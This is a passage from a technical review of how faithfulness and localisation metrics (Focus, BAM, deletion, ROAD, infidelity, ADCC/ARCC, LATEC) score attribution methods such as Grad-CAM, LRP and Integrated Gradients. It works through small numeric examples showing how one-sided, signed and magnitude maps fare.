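Arras and colleagues tested their two scores on a network that answers questions about rendered scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each scene contains between 3 and 10 objects, and the mask covers the one in question. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, and only correct answers counted in the comparison. These are some of the average scores:

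| Method | Mass accuracy, all questions | Mass accuracy, large objects only | Rank accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, mainly the positive rule | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The middle column includes only masks of at least 1,000 pixels. Every method scores higher there, and the plain gradient moves from fourth place to second. Arras and colleagues take this as a sign that questions about large, unobstructed objects are easier for the network. But larger masks also produce higher scores by chance and include more of the relevance that spills over an object's edge. The raw scores can't separate these effects.

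The scores are also somewhat optimistic because, for each method, Arras and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on these same questions, including how to turn three colour channels into one non-negative value. Integrated Gradients depended heavily on its settings, and both of its scores fell to 0.27 with a black baseline instead of the average colour.

Even when the mask included every object in the scene, Grad-CAM's mass accuracy was only 0.32, so about two thirds of its relevance lay on the empty background. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of gradients over all locations, which matters more here than in ordinary classification because the question makes only one object relevant.

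### The Focus study

Grad-CAM did far better on mosaics. The Focus study compared six attribution methods on three networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18) and four datasets:

- Dogs vs. Cats, with two classes and 200 mosaics
- MAMe, photographs of museum artworks sorted by material and technique, with 2,900 mosaics
- MIT67, indoor scenes of 67 kinds, with 6,700 mosaics
- ImageNet, with 10,000 mosaics

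LIME was too slow for the last two datasets. For methods that give negative relevance, the study set every negative value to zero. The table shows average Focus scores for ResNet-18 on two datasets, and the range of averages over all the networks and datasets tested:

| Method | Dogs vs. Cats | ImageNet | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.79–0.97 |
| LRP | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.60–0.97 |
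| LIME | 0.97 | not tested | 0.67–0.97 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50–0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50–0.58 |

Grad-CAM had the highest average in 8 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, LRP in three and LIME in one. Grad-CAM++ scored lower than Grad-CAM in all 12. This fits the earlier example with three locations, where Grad-CAM assigned relevance of 1 to the object and 0 to the counter-evidence, while Grad-CAM++ assigned 3 and 1. If the counter-evidence lies on a tile of another class, Focus is 1 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for Grad-CAM++.

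To check that Focus depends on the model, the study applied Grad-CAM to 2,812 cat-and-dog mosaics, using a trained VGG16 and one with random weights. The average Focus was 0.94 with the trained network and 0.49 with the random one. In a second test, randomising only the last layer lowered the average to about 0.5 on all three networks tested. Both tests used only Grad-CAM, so they don't show that the other methods' scores would fall in the same way.

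Scores also tended to be higher when the two cat photographs were next to each other, possibly because relevance that spilled over the border between them still counted as correct. The study therefore placed the tiles at random.

LRP's high scores call for some caution because the study used the positive rule in most convolutional layers. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested how much this rule contributes. They used a version of LRP with a parameter γ that controls how strongly positive contributions outweigh negative ones. Both count equally at γ = 0, and the method approaches the positive rule as γ grows. LRP located the target class poorly at the pixel level with γ values up to 0.01, but did well with larger values.

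The proposed explanation for LRP's high Focus score is that the positive rule carries the signs from the last layers down to the pixels unchanged. Those signs are mostly right, and Focus counts only positive relevance, so the score is high even though the map leaves out negative contributions in the layers between. A high score is therefore good evidence about the last layers but weaker evidence about the rest of the network.

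### What setting negative values to zero does to noisy maps

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored close to chance in most of the Focus study, perhaps partly because the study set negative values to zero pixel by pixel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a cat have relevance +4 and −3, and two on a dog have +3 and −4. The cat pixels add up to +1 and the dog pixels to −1, which is correct for the class "cat". Setting the negative values to zero before summing leaves 4 on the cat and 3 on the dog, for a Focus of only 4/7, or about 0.57. Averaging each pair first gives +0.5 for both cat pixels and −0.5 for both dog pixels, and setting negative values to zero then gives a Focus of 1.

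Rao and colleagues found this effect in real networks. On VGG11, they blurred signed maps from Integrated Gradients before scoring the positive part. With a wide enough blur, these maps located the target class better than Grad-CAM. Blurring concentrated positive relevance on the target image and negative relevance outside it. It also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they agreed more about which mosaics were hard.

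Blurring doesn't always help. For the gradient multiplied by the input, it helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which recentres values between layers and so changes some of their signs. When they added it to a VGG11, blurring no longer helped.

### Counter-evidence as a false positive

Magnitude maps can lose points for being right. Take a mosaic with one relevant pixel on a cat and one on a car. The cat pixel raises the score for "cat" by 3, and the car pixel lowers it by 2:

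| Map | Cat pixel | Car pixel | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, negative values ignored | 3 | −2 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Rectified | 3 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Magnitude | 3 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The car pixel is evidence against "cat". The magnitude map shows that the pixel matters, but the metric counts all relevance on the car as support for "cat" and records a false positive. The rectified map avoids this because it assigns no relevance to the car.

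The penalty is largest for models with two classes. If a classifier only distinguishes cats from dogs, the dogs in a mosaic may count against "cat" as strongly as the cats count for it. A perfect magnitude map then puts half its relevance on the dogs and gets a Focus of 0.5, the same as random relevance. Magnitude maps can also get undeserved credit, because evidence against the class counts as a true positive if it lies on a cat.

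The same thing can happen in the pointing game if the strongest counter-evidence becomes the highest point of a magnitude map. For a fair comparison, evaluators can set the negative values in the signed map to zero. If only the magnitudes are available, a low Focus score could mean either that the map is poor or that it correctly shows counter-evidence.

### Objects that should not matter

Some tests measure relevance where there should be little or none, without specifying where the evidence should lie. They suit one-sided methods because they count only false positives. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced one such test, BAM, made by pasting objects into photographs of scenes. Its 100,000 images pair each of 10 kinds of object, such as a dog or a backpack, with each of 10 kinds of scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest.

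One network learned to name the object and another learned to name the scene. Without the object, the first network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance level, while the second network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. Only the first network therefore depends on the object, and a good attribution method should show this difference.

One could simply measure how little relevance a map for the scene network puts on the object, but an all-zero map would then get a perfect score. Yang and Kim use comparisons instead:

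- The model contrast score is the average relevance of the object's pixels for the object network minus that for the scene network. An all-zero map gets 0.
- The input dependence rate compares two versions of an image for the scene network, with and without the pasted object. It is the share of images in which the region gets less relevance when the object is there. The chance level is about 50%.
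- The input independence rate uses a dog-like patch that they optimised to leave the network's outputs almost unchanged. It is the share of images in which adding the patch changes the region's average relevance by less than 10%.

The third measure is easy to game, since a map of all ones never changes and gets 100%.

Yang and Kim kept only positive relevance. Among the methods that score pixels, Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast score, and Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the best input dependence rates. On the third test, most of the other methods gave the useless patch much more relevance in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim suspect that multiplying by the input causes some of these errors, because a clearly visible patch then shows up in the map whether or not the network uses it.

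Keeping only positive relevance was important here. In most images, removing the pasted object raised the scene network's confidence, so the object was evidence against the scene. A magnitude map would therefore highlight the object and fail the test.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) enlarged the dataset to 53 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene, and found that the model contrast score depends on how a map is scaled. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM had the highest score, 0.49, while contrastive Excitation Backprop, another one-sided method, scored 0.27. But Grad-CAM's maps have high values over large areas. When the paper compared the object's share of each map's total relevance instead of its average relevance, contrastive Excitation Backprop came first with 0.65 and Grad-CAM came last with 0.21. Shares are safer for comparing methods whose maps have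 different scales.

### Image areas that cannot matter

The scene network in BAM could still use a pasted object slightly. A stricter test prevents part of the image from influencing the output at all. Rao and colleagues did this with grids of four photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They began with the grid pointing game, in which the four photographs show different classes and the score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the target photograph. The chance level is 0.25.

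In this version, the network can still respond to similar features elsewhere in the grid. When a grid contained two breeds of dog, covering the second dog changed the score for the first breed, so relevance on the second dog was not necessarily a mistake. Rao and colleagues therefore disconnected the photographs so that only the target photograph could affect the score. They also put another photograph of the target class in the opposite corner. A method that highlights everything resembling the class will mark both photographs, even though the second cannot affect the score.

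Each version of the test used 2,000 maps per method. Methods that use the ordinary gradient, such as Integrated Gradients, were almost perfect when the photographs were disconnected, because the gradient is exactly zero in a disconnected photograph. Grad-CAM did worse than on the ordinary grid and highlighted both photographs of the target class.

Grad-CAM can misplace relevance because it averages the gradient over the whole grid. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 on both target-class photographs and 0 on the others, and the gradient is 1 on the connected photograph and 0 on the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to get a weight of 0.25, then multiplies the activations by this weight. Both target-class photographs get 0.25 × 4 = 1, so only half the relevance is on the connected one. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each location instead gives 4 and 0, which puts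 all the relevance on the connected photograph. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging, did not have this problem.

The test is fair to magnitude maps because relevance of either sign in a disconnected photograph is an error. It is too lenient on signed methods if it counts only positive relevance.

The comparison also shows that a method's apparent quality depends on the layer it explains. Grad-CAM usually explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients usually explains the whole network. On the ordinary grid, Integrated Gradients did poorly at the pixel level but about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied it to the same layer. The 2023 study found the same pattern in seven networks. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage in the Focus study may therefore come from its easier task.

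Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a blind area into a version of VGG16 by permanently setting to zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last convolutional layer to the rest of the network. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output. After training, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.4% without the blind area.

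They tested it on images with two objects of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the blind area. One set combines pairs of ImageNet photographs, and a generative model produced the other. The score is the square root of the sum of squared relevance in the blind area, divided by the same quantity for the whole image. Lower is better, and these are the averages:

| Map | Photograph pairs | Generated images |
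|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Score-CAM | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| EigenCAM | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| All ones, for comparison | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Each score is the square root of the share of squared relevance in the blind area, not the share of relevance itself. A map of all ones therefore scores √0.24 = 0.49, although only 24% of its relevance is there. Grad-CAM's 0.23 corresponds to about 5% of its squared relevance, much less than an even spread would put there, but still an error because the correct value is zero. EigenCAM did slightly worse than the map of all ones.

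HiResCAM gets a perfect score because, like Layer-CAM, it multiplies gradients and activations at each location. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the other methods' errors to using one weight for a whole channel, even when later layers use only part of it. This suggests that the errors are a risk in networks that can treat locations differently after the last convolutional layer, such as VGG16. In networks such as ResNet, that layer leads straight into an average over all locations, so the gradient is the same everywhere in a channel and Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information.

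They also proved that, for a simple network with random weights and enough channels, Grad-CAM's expected score in a blind area is positive wherever the image isn't black. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because with random weights the weighted sum at each location is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average has to be positive.

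### Precision without coverage

All these tests favor maps that leave things out. A map with a single well-placed pixel would get a perfect Focus or mass accuracy score and pass the blind-area test. Rao and colleagues therefore describe their disconnected grid as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good method, since it does not test whether the relevance within the target photograph is correct.

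Precision should therefore be reported with a measure of coverage. If the features that the model uses are known, recall with a fixed denominator measures this. With only a mask, rank accuracy can help, because a score of 1 requires the top K pixels to fill the mask. But if the mask covers a whole dog and the model recognises the dog by its head alone, rank accuracy penalises a faithful map. On a mosaic, one could at least report how many pixels hold, say, 90% of the positive relevance, which would show whether the relevance is concentrated in a few pixels.

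Li and colleagues found the opposite problem, that a map can highlight too much and still score well in the pointing game. Their results are averages over two datasets and two networks. Grad-CAM and RISE nearly tied in the pointing game, at 0.754 and 0.750. Li and colleagues then measured what share of the pixels scoring above half of a map's maximum lay on the object. Grad-CAM scored 0.577 and RISE 0.217, the lowest of the seven methods. They suggest that RISE's masked images confuse the network. Another possible reason is the offset in RISE's scores, which can lift much of the background above half the maximum.

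A low score on any test with masks or ordinary mosaics can also come from the model rather than the attribution method. In the Focus study, Grad-CAM scored 0.82 on one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas but 0.49 on another, where it highlighted the round shield on an iguana's cheek. The shield looks like the eyespots on a peacock's feathers, so the network may have used it as evidence for "peacock".

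To find shortcuts, Li and colleagues searched for images that a network classified correctly and confidently although the highest point of the Grad-CAM map missed the object. To rule out bad maps, they also required that the class probability rise quickly when they restored the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred copy of the image. Some of the images they found showed people whom the network recognised by their motorbikes. The same network also predicted a person in a photograph that showed only a motorbike.

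## Metrics that delete, insert or rank features

Shortcuts such as the motorbike make any metric that compares a map with a mask unreliable, but perturbation metrics don't need a mask. They remove features from the input, or add them to an empty input, in the order or amount set by the map, and record how the model's output changes. If a network recognises people by their motorbikes, removing the motorbike lowers the score for "person", so the metric gives a good rating to a map that highlights the motorbike.

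These metrics can score almost any map that assigns only positive relevance. The meaning of the score depends on whether the metric uses only the order of the features or also their values, and on how negative values were removed from the map.

### Removing features in order

Deletion removes the most relevant features first. In an image, it replaces a few pixels at a time with a fixed colour, such as black, and plots the probability of the target class against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a low area is good because removing important pixels should make the probability drop early. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most relevant pixels first, so a high area is good. Another variant removes the least relevant features first, and the output should then stay high for as long as possible.

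These are the outputs of the four-feature model, f = 3a + b − 2c + 0d, as features are removed one by one:

| Map | Most relevant first | Outputs | Least relevant first | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | a, b, d, c | 2, −1, −2, −2, 0 | c, d, b, a | 2, 4, 4, 3, 0 |
| Rectified, c placed last | a, b, d, c | 2, −1, −2, −2, 0 | c, d, b, a | 2, 4, 4, 3, 0 |
| Rectified, d placed last | a, b, c, d | 2, −1, −2, 0, 0 | d, c, b, a | 2, 2, 4, 3, 0 |
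| Magnitude | a, c, b, d | 2, −1, 1, 0, 0 | d, b, c, a | 2, 2, 1, 3, 0 |

When features are removed from least to most relevant, the signed map ranks c first for removal, and the output rises from 2 to 4. The rectified map gives c and d the same score, so either may go first. Under the magnitude map, d is removed first and then b, which supports the output, while c stays in. The magnitude map also does badly on deletion, where removing c second raises the output from −1 to 1.

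Insertion uses the same inputs as removing the least relevant features first, but in reverse order, so reporting both adds little unless they fill the missing features differently. For the signed map, the outputs during insertion are 0, 3, 4, 4 and 2.

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, replaces removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings, which makes the gap less conspicuous than a black patch. It works with either order. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses both, removing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels from each end of the ranking:

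ROAD = average of (probability without the least relevant pixels − probability without the most relevant pixels)

The same calculation for the four-feature model, with one, two and three features replaced by zeros, gives 5.33 for the signed map and 2 for the magnitude map. The rectified map gets 5.33 or 4, depending on how the tie is broken. A random order would average 0, so even the magnitude map contains some useful information.

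A map can rank features correctly without negative values. Rescaling the signed map to run from 0 to 1 gives (1, 0.6, 0, 0.4), which still ranks c below d and so scores 5.33. RISE can also preserve this order in principle, because its offset leaves a harmful pixel below an irrelevant one. Metrics that use only the order therefore treat such maps like signed ones. They penalise rectified maps only through ties, and magnitude maps for ranking counter-evidence too high.

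In real classifiers the loss is often smaller than in this example, because the metrics usually measure a probability. If the network is already 99% confident, removing counter-evidence can add at most one percentage point. The sign matters more when the network is unsure or when the target class is not the one it predicted.

### Ties at zero

If Grad-CAM's ReLU sets half of an image's pixels to zero, the least relevant 20% and 40% consist entirely of tied pixels. Which of them are removed then depends on the sorting routine, which may go row by row from the top of the image. This affects deletion less, because the first half of its curve involves only pixels with positive relevance.

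A test that Zhang and colleagues designed for another purpose also shows the effect of ties. On their network that counts white pixels, they scored a map of random values and a map of all ones, in which every pixel ties. The random map had an area of 0.50 on both insertion and deletion, as expected. The map of all ones had 0.44 on both, which is worse than random for insertion but better for deletion. Neither map contains any information, so the difference must come from the order in which the code took the tied pixels.

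The code apparently used different orders in the two tests for the map of all ones. On this network, a method's insertion and deletion areas should add up to 1 if the order is the same. They very nearly do for the other methods, but for the map of all ones they add up to 0.89.

Breaking ties at random and averaging over several runs removes this bias. Removing all tied features in a single step also works, but makes the curve coarser. A score for a rectified map is hard to interpret without knowing the tie rule and the share of features with exactly zero relevance.

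### Metrics that use the values

Two common metrics compare the size of the relevance with the size of the change in output. One is sensitivity-n, the test in which Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of n features. It is the correlation between the total relevance of each set and the drop in output when that set is removed. The other, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the two quantities, at least in its simplest form:

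infidelity = average of (relevance of the removed features − drop in output)²

Removing a, b, c and d one at a time lowers the output of the four-feature model by 3, 1, −2 and 0. The three maps compare with these values as follows:

| Map | Relevance of a, b, c, d | Correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3, 1, −2, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rectified | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0.37 | 4 |

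The rectified map misses the effect of c by 2, while the magnitude map misses it by 4 because it predicts a change in the wrong direction. After squaring, the magnitude map's error counts four times as much. A map of all zeros has an infidelity of 3.5, which is better than the magnitude map's by this metric. Using larger sets of features doesn't improve the magnitude map's correlation either, because in a linear model the correlation over all sets of two or three features is the same as for single features.

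Infidelity depends on a map's scale and zero point, both of which sensitivity-n ignores. Dividing the signed map by its largest value gives (1, 0.33, −0.67, 0), whose infidelity is 1.56. This is worse than the unscaled rectified map's score of 1, even though the signs and proportions are still correct. Infidelity is therefore fair only if relevance is in the same units as the output, which is not true of a Grad-CAM map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One solution is to multiply each map by the factor that minimizes its infidelity. The signed map then scores 0 again, the rectified map stays at 1, and the magnitude map improves to 2.86.

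### Inputs the network has never seen

An image with thousands of pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may change because the image is strange, whether or not the removed pixels mattered.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this distorts the results, using their hand-built colour-counting network. They replaced removed pixels with black, a colour to which one version of the network responds unpredictably. They ranked eight attribution methods by each metric and compared these rankings with the ranking by F1 against the ground truth. The rank correlations were:

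| Metric | Network that reacts to unseen colours | Network that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

On the network that reacts to unseen colours, the insertion ranking bore almost no relation to the correct ranking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perturbation metrics are unreliable in this situation, which easily arises in practice.

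The direction of this result is plausible, but the numbers are unreliable. With only eight methods, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the six does. The rankings in the paper's appendix also give different correlations: −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the first network, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the second. All three metrics still do better on the second network, but sensitivity-n drops from best to worst of the three there. The appendix also describes the second network inconsistently, as free of the effect in a heading and as still susceptible to it in the text below.

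The comparison also defines the correct ranking differently for the two networks. According to the appendix, it uses F1 on supporting pixels alone for the first network and F1 on all relevant pixels for the second. This matters for one-sided methods such as information-bottleneck attribution, which came second of the eight on supporting pixels but seventh on insertion and sensitivity-n, and last on deletion. Unseen colours may not explain all of this gap, because the perturbation metrics reward a method for ranking pixels of rival colours below the background. F1 on supporting pixels ignores that ordering, and a one-sided map of this kind cannot produce it.

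The correlations were much higher on the network that counts white pixels, at 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00 over eleven methods. But agreement with the ground truth was almost guaranteed, because no pixel there lowers the output and Zhang and colleagues had adapted the metrics so that they effectively count how many relevant pixels have been changed.

ROAD tries to keep perturbed images realistic by blending, whereas ROAR (Remove and Retrain) retrains the network on the perturbed images. A large loss of accuracy after retraining is supposed to mean that the removed pixels contained a lot of information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, show how this can fail. When they removed 70% of the pixels from small photographs, mainly from the centre where the object is, the retrained network reached an accuracy of 0.66. When they also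 removed a small patch near the edge whose position depended on the class, accuracy was 0.88, because the network had learned to read the class from the patch's position. An attribution map can leak the class in the same way, through the shape of the region it selects.

### Trivial maps and combined scores

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced a different kind of perturbation metric, Average Drop, together with Grad-CAM++. It multiplies every pixel by its relevance, scaled to between 0 and 1, so that only the highlighted parts stay fully visible. If p is the original probability of the target class and q is the probability for the masked image, then

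Average Drop = max(0, p − q) / p

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 0.25, and lower is better. (*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* prints q as the denominator, presumably by mistake, since the drop could then exceed 1.)

Average Drop suits one-sided maps because a negative value would invert a pixel instead of hiding it. But it barely distinguishes between these maps. In the four-feature model, multiplying the inputs by the rectified map, scaled to a maximum of 1, gives an output of 3.33. The magnitude map gives 2, as does a map of all ones. None of these is below the original output of 2, so all three maps get a perfect score. Average Drop doesn't penalize marking irrelevant features, and a map of all ones always gets a perfect score because it leaves the input unchanged.

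ADCC is meant to prevent this by combining Average Drop with complexity and coherency in a harmonic mean, which is low if any of its parts is low. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map of all ones has the worst possible complexity. Coherency is the correlation between the map and the one the attribution method produces for the masked image.

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

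*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* tested whether trivial maps could get good scores, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny). One map had random values, another was 1 everywhere except for a single 0, and the third was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. The third map's Average Drop and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real methods such as Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM. All three maps scored low on ROAD and on ARCC, the paper's own metric, which replaces the Average Drop term in ADCC with ROAD.

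The third map scores well on ADCC because multiplying a photograph by 0.5 only darkens it, and a network can usually still recognise the object. The map's complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 if it is the same every time. If the drop is also 0, ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. The map does badly on ROAD because almost all its pixels tie, which makes the removal order meaningless.

Another advantage of ARCC over ROAD is that it responds to the values in a map. Raising a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8 turns a relevance of 0.1 into 0.75 and makes the heatmap far broader, but keeps the values in the same order. In the paper's example, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

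To check which metric best reflects map quality, the paper also trained the four networks to recognise small coloured shapes on pages from *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds contained no information about the class, so the correct map should cover only the shape. Across ten attribution methods, ARCC had the highest correlation with how closely the maps matched the correct one. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets.

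The result for small shapes probably overstates how well ARCC works, because its complexity term rewards small maps and small maps were correct by design. If a network uses half the image, a faithful map has to be broad, and the complexity term lowers its score. ARCC also needs a rule for negative ROAD values, which occur when a map's order is worse than random. With a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD of −0.5, the formula gives 3, although the score should never exceed 1. Setting negative ROAD values to 0 first would avoid this.

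The paper scales every map to between 0 and 1 before scoring, which creates another problem for signed methods. If it does this by linearly rescaling values from −1 to 1, irrelevant pixels end up at 0.5. Complexity is then about 0.5 when most pixels are irrelevant, and ARCC can't exceed 0.75 even if ROAD and coherency are perfect. A signed method's low ARCC may therefore be due more to the scaling than to the method.

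### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues proposed perturbation counterparts of precision and recall. Soundness is the share of a map's relevance that lies on features the model finds predictive. Completeness is the share of all predictive information that lies in the features the map marks. (It has nothing to do with relevance adding up to the output.) Nobody knows which features a trained network finds predictive, so Li and colleagues infer this from its accuracy. They measure soundness in three steps:

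1. Start from empty images, add the most relevant 2% of pixels to each, and then add another 1% at a time. Fill in the missing pixels by blending, as in ROAD.
2. Measure the accuracy over the whole dataset after each step. If it has risen by less than 0.01, count the relevance of the new pixels as misplaced.
3. At a chosen level of accuracy, divide the correctly placed relevance by all the relevance added so far.

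The completeness metric removes every pixel whose relevance exceeds a threshold and measures how much accuracy falls. A larger fall means the map highlighted more of the predictive pixels.

Neither metric needs signed relevance. Li and colleagues define relevance as zero or positive, so one-sided maps fit without changes and signed maps need converting. But the definition cannot represent evidence against the output. It assumes that if a model is more accurate with one set of features than with another, the first set contains more predictive information. In the four-feature model, a and b give an output of 4, while a, b and c give 2. If a higher output means higher accuracy, a and b would have to contain more information than a, b and c, which is impossible.

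This assumption lowers the scores of magnitude maps. When features are added in the magnitude map's order, a raises the output, c lowers it and b raises it again. The relevance of c counts as misplaced, so soundness is 4/6 = 0.67, compared with 1 for the rectified map. Removing all marked features lowers the output by 4 for the rectified map but by only 2 for the magnitude map, because it also marks c. The rectified map therefore looks more complete even though it leaves out a feature the model uses.

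The new metrics, completeness and soundness, respond to values as well as order. Li and colleagues altered the maps of three methods on VGG16 so that the pixels' relevance changed greatly but their order hardly changed. They then measured the smallest distance between the resulting curves, where a distance near 0 means that a metric doesn't distinguish the maps. It was 0.503 for completeness and 0.183 for soundness, but only 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD. The test doesn't show that the new metrics give better scores to correct values.

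A metric that is sensitive to relevance values can also give a map a higher score after a change that leaves the order of its features the same. Li and colleagues applied SmoothGrad and its squared and variance versions to Integrated Gradients, and all three improved the soundness of its maps. Only SmoothGrad itself, which keeps the sign, also improved completeness. Squaring may account for some of the gain in soundness. If a correct pixel has a relevance of 3 and a wrong one has 1, soundness is 0.75, but squaring both values raises it to 0.90 without changing their order.

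Li and colleagues compared attribution methods and found that Grad-CAM and information-bottleneck attribution did well on soundness, while extremal perturbation did well on completeness. No method was best at both. They suggest choosing a method by how harmful each kind of error would be, with completeness mattering more in medicine, where missing a relevant feature could be dangerous.

### How far the metrics disagree

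With so many metrics available, it matters whether they rank attribution methods in the same order. LATEC, a large benchmark published in 2024, suggests that they often do not. Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, used it to compare 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. For images, they combined three datasets with three networks. These are some of the resulting ranks, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

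| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | IROF | Infidelity | Mean over 11 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 13 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Score-CAM | 9 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 4.8 |

Score-CAM is a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, and IROF is a version of deletion that removes whole image segments. On deletion, the three signed methods at the bottom of the table rank first to third, and the three one-sided methods at the top of the table rank 12th to 14th. On ROAD, all three one-sided methods rank above all three signed ones. Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation is 0.81 between insertion and deletion but −0.18 between deletion and ROAD. A study that reported only deletion or only ROAD could therefore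 find one-sided methods worse or better than signed ones, depending on which metric it used.

This reversal probably has more to do with the size of the highlighted areas than with sign. Grad-CAM and its relatives highlight broad regions, while the signed methods in the table score individual pixels. ROAD fills a removed pixel from its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels does little damage compared with removing a whole region. Deletion with a fixed colour, by contrast, turns scattered pixels into noise that can confuse a network. The IROF results fit this explanation, since IROF removes whole regions and the three one-sided methods take the first three places.

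Raw attention, which takes relevance directly from a transformer's attention weights, ranks first on infidelity, and Score-CAM ranks second. Neither produces negative values, even though missing signs should affect infidelity more than the other metrics. The scale of the maps may explain this, because a map with small values makes small errors. In the four-feature model, even a blank map scored better than the magnitude map.

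Klein and colleagues also tested whether the faithfulness metrics agree more than random rankings would. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the ranks of Grad-CAM varied significantly less than random ones in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for Integrated Gradients, 11% for Score-CAM and an average of 44% over all methods. Averaging the ranks hides such disagreement. Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients have similar mean ranks, 7.9 and 7.5, although one ranks 12 places higher on deletion and the other ranks 9 places higher on ROAD.

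Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carry over from one dataset to another, but that for Grad-CAM and its relatives they carry over less reliably from one network to another. Li and colleagues found an exception across datasets when they changed what the network had to learn. Under ROAD, Grad-CAM beat Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on a network trained on ordinary small photographs. When Li and colleagues stamped each photograph with a number indicating its label and trained a network on the stamped images, both signed methods did much better than Grad-CAM.

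## Choosing and reporting metrics for one-sided methods

In LATEC, Grad-CAM and related methods rank near the bottom on deletion and near the top on ROAD, so anyone who picks metrics after seeing the scores can make these methods look good or bad. It is safer to pick the metrics in advance, based on what the raw maps contain and what their users need to know.

### Inspecting the raw maps

The first step is to look at each method's maps before any normalisation or plotting, because both can remove negative values. Four numbers from a hundred or so maps cover most of what matters:

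- the smallest value, which shows whether the method is one-sided
- the negative share of the total absolute relevance, since a method with 2% negative relevance behaves almost like a one-sided one
- the share of features with a relevance of exactly zero, which cause ties in rankings
- the number of maps that are zero everywhere

Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM returned all-zero maps for some of their questions, and they excluded those questions. This is defensible, but the average score then covers only the questions with nonzero maps, so the number of excluded questions should be reported alongside it.

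None of these numbers reveals what a zero means. For methods that score input features directly, running the four-feature model f = 3a + b − 2c + 0d through the same code settles it, because c counts against the output and the model ignores d:

| Method | Relevance of a, b, c, d | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, 1, −2, 0 | No contribution |
| LRP, positive rule | 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | No contribution, or evidence against the output |
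| Gradient saliency | 3, 1, 2, 0 | No effect in either direction |
| RISE, each feature visible half the time | 2.5, 1.5, 0, 1 | Nothing in particular; the ignored feature scores 1 |

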